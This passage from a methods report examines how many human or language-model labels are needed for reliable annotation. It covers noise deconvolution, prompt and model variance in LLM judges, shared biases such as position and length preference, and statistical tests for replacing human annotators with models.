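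In DICES, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations. When the resampling kept track of the raters, separating the models by accuracy took 5,000 labels, at 40 per conversation. Without that tracking, the same number of labels gave a *p*-value of 0.019 instead of 0.045, which overstated the evidence. When the models were closer in quality, 25,000 labels were enough to separate them without tracking, but even 50,000 were not enough with it.

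The best number of labels per item for accuracy was therefore 40 on DICES, compared with 1 in *Forest vs Tree*. This is partly because, with one label per item, resampling that tracks raters on DICES has a single person label the entire test, so that person's habits affect every item. Dorner and Hardt assume a new annotator for each item, so individual habits average out. The "models" in the resampling are also groups of human raters, so with one label per item the good model is one other person.

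On the toxic comments, where each group of people had labelled a batch of 20, one label per comment was still best for accuracy. Keeping the batches together raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500. With one label on each of 2,500 comments, the test draws on about 125 batches, so no one person has much influence. A builder who follows Dorner and Hardt's advice should therefore spread the work over many annotators.

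### Removing momentary noise before scoring

Dorner and Hardt count every departure from the majority as an error, while the simulations count all variation in the ratings as part of the target. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues try to remove annotators' momentary slips and keep their lasting differences of opinion. They score a model against each annotator's "primary label", the label that person would give most often if they labelled the item repeatedly without remembering earlier answers.

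The method starts with items that the same people labelled twice. If a person departs from their primary label with probability *f*, two labels disagree with probability *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives

*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2.

Few annotators label the same item often enough to calculate *f* for each person and item, so Gordon and colleagues grouped items by how evenly the votes were split. They used Jigsaw, a dataset of 1.8 million online comments labelled for toxicity, with about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments where 55 to 60 per cent of annotators chose the same label, people changed their own label 29.1 per cent of the time when they labelled a comment again, so *f* is about 0.18.

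The method next corrects the votes for noise. If 60 per cent of labels on a comment are "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is (0.60 − 0.18)/(1 − 2 × 0.18), or about 66 per cent. The corrected split is less even. The method then draws about ten primary labels per item in these proportions and scores the model against all of them.

Gordon and colleagues first scored an imaginary model that always gives the majority answer. It would score perfectly on an ordinary test set with majority labels. The table gives its accuracy on four other datasets.

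| Task | Accuracy on individual labels (%) | Accuracy after removing noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of climate articles | 49.1 | 62.6 |
| Adult content on websites | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| Meanings of words | 98.7 | 99.7 |

Performance on Jigsaw is measured by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The imaginary model got 0.697 on individual labels and 0.734 after the noise was removed. A real model got 0.973 on majority labels but 0.726 on primary labels. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic, fell only slightly, from 0.527 to 0.514. Its recall, the share of toxic labels it matched, fell from 0.827 to 0.499.

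The lower scores measure how well one decision per comment suits people who disagree, so they do not show that the real model had become worse at finding the majority answer. A website that must either keep or remove a comment will displease some of its users even if it always follows the majority.

The imaginary model's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could reach. Gordon and colleagues describe its other scores the same way, but a classifier could score higher on some of those measures. The real model's recall of 0.499 is slightly higher than the imaginary model's 0.494, and a model that called every comment toxic would have a recall of 1. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could also have a higher ROC AUC than one that only answers "yes" or "no".

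The results also depend on the estimate of *f*. For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues predict each person's answers from those of similar annotators and treat the prediction errors as noise. On Jigsaw, where they could compare this with the estimate from repeated labels, it raised the average *f* from 0.122 to 0.163 and the imaginary model's ROC AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. If annotators repeat some labels from memory, that would lower both figures, because the method would remove too little noise and treat some momentary slips as lasting opinions.

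To check the method, Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases in which a person had labelled the same Jigsaw comment at least three times, and took that person's most common answer as the primary label. They then applied the method to one label per person. It moved the imaginary model's accuracy 27 per cent of the way towards its accuracy on the primary labels, and its ROC AUC 36 per cent of the way. The method estimated the average amount of noise well, with an *f* of 0.112 against the observed 0.101, but removed only part of the noise's effect on the scores.

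## Language models as repeated annotators

A language model has no memory of earlier requests unless someone includes them in its input, so researchers can use one to repeat a measurement independently, almost exactly as classical test theory describes. A prompt consists of the instructions and the item, and a run is one repetition of the same prompt with the same model.

### What repeated runs measure

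A language model computes a probability for each possible label, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Repeated runs can therefore give different labels, as a human annotator can. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2, two runs disagree 32 per cent of the time. For one-word labels, researchers can sometimes read the probabilities directly and calculate the error variance without repeated runs.

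A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1, which turns 0.8 into 0.94 and cuts the disagreement between runs to 11 per cent. At zero, it always takes the most probable answer, so an item with a 0.51 probability of "yes" gets that label as consistently as one with 0.99. For one-word labels, this has the same effect as a majority vote over endless runs, so it removes random slips but keeps every mistake the model makes more than half the time.

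Some noise remains even at temperature zero, because small differences in how computers round numbers can change the result. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, asking it to compare two business descriptions. The probability of choosing the first ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and they report that a range this wide persists at temperature zero.

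### Changing the wording, the order or the model

Camuffo and colleagues then changed one condition at a time, keeping the same two businesses. The table shows how much each change shifted the probability of choosing one of them.

| Change to the prompt | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 3.2 (not significant) |
| Nouns in place of verbs | 16.5 |
| Clauses in a different order, compared with the other wordings | 8.4 to 28.1 |
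| Endorsement by a famous investor instead of an unknown person | 12.7 |
| "Better written" instead of "more likely to succeed" | 12.7 |
| Role of founder instead of investor | 15.8 |
| Role of environmental activist instead of investor | 69.4 |

Some of these shifts are not measurement error. A careful human annotator would also answer differently when asked which description is better written, and an activist may well judge a business differently from an investor. The first three rows are better evidence of unreliability because the meaning of the question did not change. The shifts were measured on only one pair of businesses, so their sizes may not apply to other items.

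The order of the options and the answer format also affected the models' judgments. Three models' answers shifted somewhat when the two descriptions swapped places. One of them, GPT-4o mini, almost always answered "no" when asked whether the first business was better, but leaned towards "yes" when it had to give a rating or a probability.

Replacing the model can reverse the answer. Six models each made the choice 20 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the first business, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second 85 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Claude Sonnet 4, a later model from the same company, on only 35 per cent of the draws. An unannounced model update may therefore be like replacing an annotator halfway through a project.

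Camuffo and colleagues also report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.026 between the models, but describe this use of kappa as partly illustrative. The figure has little meaning here because kappa depends on differences between items, and a single repeated item has none. We would expect a kappa near zero even if all six models had chosen the first business with the same probability.

### Why agreement between runs can mislead

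The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, November 2026) uses generalizability theory to separate these sources of variation. The items are 120 written requests by learners of English for more time on an assignment. Three models rate how appropriate each request is, from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination, which makes 7,200 ratings. All the data are simulated from variances that Kishore chose, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models.

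| Source of variance | Variance |
|---|---|
| Response | 1.089 |
| Prompt | 0.053 |
| Model | 0.077 |
| Response × prompt | 0.052 |
| Response × model | 0.154 |
| Prompt × model | 0.009 |
| Response × prompt × model | 0.072 |
| Run-to-run noise and anything unexplained | 0.108 |

Krippendorff's alpha between runs is 0.91 to 0.94 for every combination of prompt and model. Each run repeats the same prompt and model, so any peculiarity in how they treat a response also repeats, and alpha counts it as a real difference between responses:

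(1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072)/(1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 1.367/1.475 = 0.93

A researcher who wants the ranking of responses to hold for other acceptable prompts and models can count only the first component as signal. The relative coefficient for a single rating is then 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. If the exact rating matters too, the differences in severity between prompts and models also count as error, and the absolute coefficient is 0.67.

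Greater disagreement between models can increase the agreement between runs. If the response × model variance were ten times larger, alpha between runs would rise to 0.96, while the relative coefficient would fall to 0.38. A high alpha between runs is therefore not evidence that another prompt or model would give similar ratings.

### How many prompts, models and runs

The same variance components can be used to calculate how many prompts, models and runs a design needs, just as for annotators and occasions. For two prompts, two models and one run, the relative error is 0.052/2 + 0.154/2 + 0.072/4 + 0.108/4 = 0.148, and the coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.148) = 0.88.

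| Prompts | Models | Runs | Ratings per response | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

In this table, reaching the 0.90 target takes six ratings per response for ranking and twelve for exact levels. Adding runs alone cannot reach it, because with one prompt and one model the relative coefficient is limited to 0.80, even with unlimited runs. With one model and unlimited prompts, the limit is 0.88.

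The designs in the table use every prompt with every model, which helps in estimating the variance components but requires more ratings than necessary once they are known. If each of the three models were given a different prompt wording, three ratings per response would give a reliability of 0.89.

For single labels, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five prompts, two models and 20 runs of each combination. With Kishore's components, the three-prompt version would take 120 ratings per response and give a coefficient of 0.91, the same as the six-rating design. Repeats may be more useful for yes-or-no labels, which may contain more run-to-run noise than Kishore's ratings. But spending the money on another model would usually help more.

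Researchers who only want the average judgment of these three models can treat the models as fixed, which raises the relative coefficient for four prompts and one run from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher coefficient does not indicate how a fourth model would rank the responses.

### Safety judgements and essay scores

In real data, too, the choice of model can matter much more than the number of runs. Messing (2026) studied judges, or models that evaluate text, on the AILuminate safety benchmark in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three judges decided whether 141 chatbot answers were safe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight runs. MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for the work.

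The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score over 141 answers. Another 16.7 per cent came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4 per cent from wordings that affected the judges differently. The wording on its own contributed less than 0.5 per cent. Run-to-run noise also contributed less than 0.5 per cent, because it was large for single answers but mostly averaged out. These shares are not comparable with Kishore's components, which are for single ratings.

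Using three prompts and three judges reduced the standard error by 49 per cent compared with using one of each, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight runs, reduced it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary in general, but the judge-related share stayed between 68 and 83 per cent whichever judge Messing left out.

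More items do not solve the problem, and can make the usual confidence interval more misleading. Suppose acceptable judges rate 50 per cent of answers as safe on average, but the chosen judge rates 48 per cent as safe. With 100 answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the interval usually includes 50. With 10,000 answers, the margin is about 1 point, and the interval nearly always misses 50. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95 per cent intervals based on one judge and one prompt included the full panel's average only 78 per cent of the time.

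Errors of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Messing cites research on 37 annotation tasks in which about 31 per cent of hypothesis tests gave the wrong conclusion when the researchers varied the model and prompt.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compares language models with human raters. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails. Two experienced examiners and seven models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the relative coefficient was 0.81 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models. The next table gives the figures for one rater and one task.

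| Text | Rater | Reliability for the same task | Reliability across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Human | 0.750 | 0.566 |
| Story | Model | 0.540 | 0.392 |
| Email | Human | 0.850 | 0.535 |
| Email | Model | 0.651 | 0.289 |

The fourth column is lower because a student who writes one good email may write a poor one next time. Most of the gap between models and people comes from the residual, which was about four and a half times as large for the models as for the people. Because the analysis has no repeated runs, this residual combines random noise with each model's consistent tendency to rate a particular text high or low.

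The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the two examiners were trained on the same exam, while the seven models varied widely in quality and are all now outdated. Seven current models might agree much better. The examiners' figures are also uncertain, because two people are too few to show how much examiners differ.

Song and colleagues also calculated the reliability of panels that mixed people and models. One person and two models were more reliable than three models. For emails, however, adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model lowered the reliability, because the models were noisier than the person and now had two-thirds of the weight in the average. A weighted average could avoid this.

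### Errors that all the runs and models share

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs from one rating to the next. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 0.5. The average of *k* models then has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/*k*, which stays above 0.5 however many models are used. Averaging repeated runs of one model leaves even more of the error, because all of that model's lasting errors recur in every run.

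A preference for the first option is a common example of a bias that repeated runs can miss. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers when the difference is clear, but picks whichever comes first in the 30 per cent of pairs that are close. It gives the same verdict every time it sees a pair in the same order, so it is perfectly reliable. Ten judges with the same bias would all agree. The Stanford chapter *Reliability* adds that accuracy on a balanced test can also hide the bias, since favouring the first answer helps as often as it hurts.

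Swapping the two answers changes the judge's verdict on the 30 per cent of close pairs, which shows that the verdict depends on their order. If researchers run every pair in both orders and average the verdicts, the close pairs become ties. This works because we know the order should not matter and can easily reverse it. It is harder to test whether a judge favours long answers, because a longer answer may be better.

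Kishore gave the simulated models, but not the simulated human raters, a preference for longer responses. The models' average ratings still passed the usual checks. They had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human ratings and agreed with individual people at least as well as those people agreed with each other. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human ratings with response length. An extra 9.5 words, one standard deviation, raised the models' ratings by 0.23 points relative to the human ones. As in the earlier example of annotators who favoured long answers, the preference also made the models' ratings look more reliable.

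There is some evidence that real models share errors. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons in American primary schools. Their ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with those of trained human observers. Hardy and Kim see this as a sign of shared bias, probably from similar training data.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because noise in the human ratings lowers their correlation with any other measure. If models with a reliability of 0.90 and observers with a reliability of 0.40 measured exactly the same quality, two models would correlate at 0.90, but a model and an observer would correlate at only 0.60. The models also all worked from the same transcripts, while the observers had watched videos of the lessons.

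The results from combining models are harder to explain by noise. Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with how much each teacher's students had learned over the year, relative to expectations. They then kept only the ratings on which three models agreed. If the models' errors were independent, this should have removed noise and strengthened any real link with learning. Instead, the link often became weaker or more negative, and giving more weight to models that scored better on teaching benchmarks had the same effect. What the models had in common was evidently a poor guide to learning in these classrooms, although the measure of learning is itself noisy.

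The models made different mistakes, however. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in error, but several larger components involved how a particular model handled a particular lesson. A different model might therefore do better on some lessons and worse on others, with no dependable improvement overall.

### Tests for replacing a human annotator

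Several teams have proposed statistical tests to decide when a model can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, require at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test works as follows for categories:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as the person left out.
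2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of the model.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for making several comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

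Suppose a model does better than a person on 8 of 100 items, the person does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the model scores 88 per cent and the person 92 per cent, a difference of 4 percentage points. Even with a margin of 10 points, the model fails this comparison because the *p*-value is 0.09. With 300 items and the same proportions, the *p*-value is 0.01 and the model wins. Failing the test on a small sample therefore does not show that the model is worse than people.

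In Calderon and colleagues' study, at least one of six models passed the test on nine of ten datasets. They also tried four ways of prompting, so up to 24 combinations of model and prompt could have passed on each dataset. The correction for multiple comparisons covers the annotators within one test, but not the choice of the best combination afterwards. Researchers who try many combinations should check the best one on new items.

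Another approach tests whether a model can replace a human annotator without changing the group's agreement much. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced each person in turn with GPT-4o mini and checked whether Krippendorff's alpha stayed within a margin. The model passed on film ratings but failed on judgements of whether political statements were true.

But the human annotators hardly agreed in either case, with an alpha of about 0.20 for the films and 0.10 for the statements. Replacing a person with random labels lowered alpha for the statements only to 0.09, partly because one replacement makes little difference in a group of 43. The model's labels did not lower it at all, but the model still failed because the estimates were too uncertain. More resampling of the data can also make the *p*-value smaller without adding any information.

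The newest test, from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), also works when different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth of its original level, so agreement can fall from 0.60 to 0.56, or from 0.20 to 0.12. The test is therefore more lenient where people agree less, and Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

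Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 with the best of five prompting methods for each model. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. Bavaresco (2025) compared 11 models with human judgements on 20 datasets and likewise found good agreement only on certain tasks, such as following instructions.

All three tests treat the human annotators' collective view as the standard. Calderon and colleagues say they do this because the correct labels are unavailable. If most annotators misread the guidelines in the same way, a model that makes the same mistake will pass, while one that reads the guidelines correctly may fail. The annotators also have to represent the people whose judgement matters. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group, and suggest running the test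 separately for each group.

### One replacement or a whole panel

Passing the test shows that a model can replace one annotator, which is much easier than replacing all of them. Suppose people make independent errors on 20 per cent of yes-or-no items, and a model always gives the wrong label on the same 10 per cent. Two people would agree with each other 68 per cent of the time, and the model would agree with a person 74 per cent of the time, so with enough items it would pass.

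| Source of the label | Wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|
| One person | 20 |
| Majority of three people | 10.4 |
| Majority of five people | 5.8 |
| One run of the model | 10 |
| Majority of five runs | 10 |
| Majority of five models with the same mistakes | 10 |

In this example, one run of the model is slightly more accurate than a vote of three people and costs far less. This is a strong case for using the model, especially when a dataset would otherwise have one human label per item. Models also do not get tired, and combining several can improve accuracy when their errors differ. In Messing's data from Chatbot Arena, where model judges rated answers on a five-point scale, averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0 to 72.5 per cent.

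The case against is that collecting more labels of the same kind improves the human labels but not the last three rows. The 10 per cent of labels that are wrong may also be concentrated in one type of item. If the model mislabels mostly sarcastic comments, a study of sarcasm will be badly wrong even though 90 per cent of all the labels are right.

Kishore and the Stanford chapter both recommend checking models against a sample that people have labelled. The sample should be random, because a sample of only the items on which models disagree would miss the mistakes they share. Several people should label each item, since a single human label in this example would be wrong twice as often as the model.
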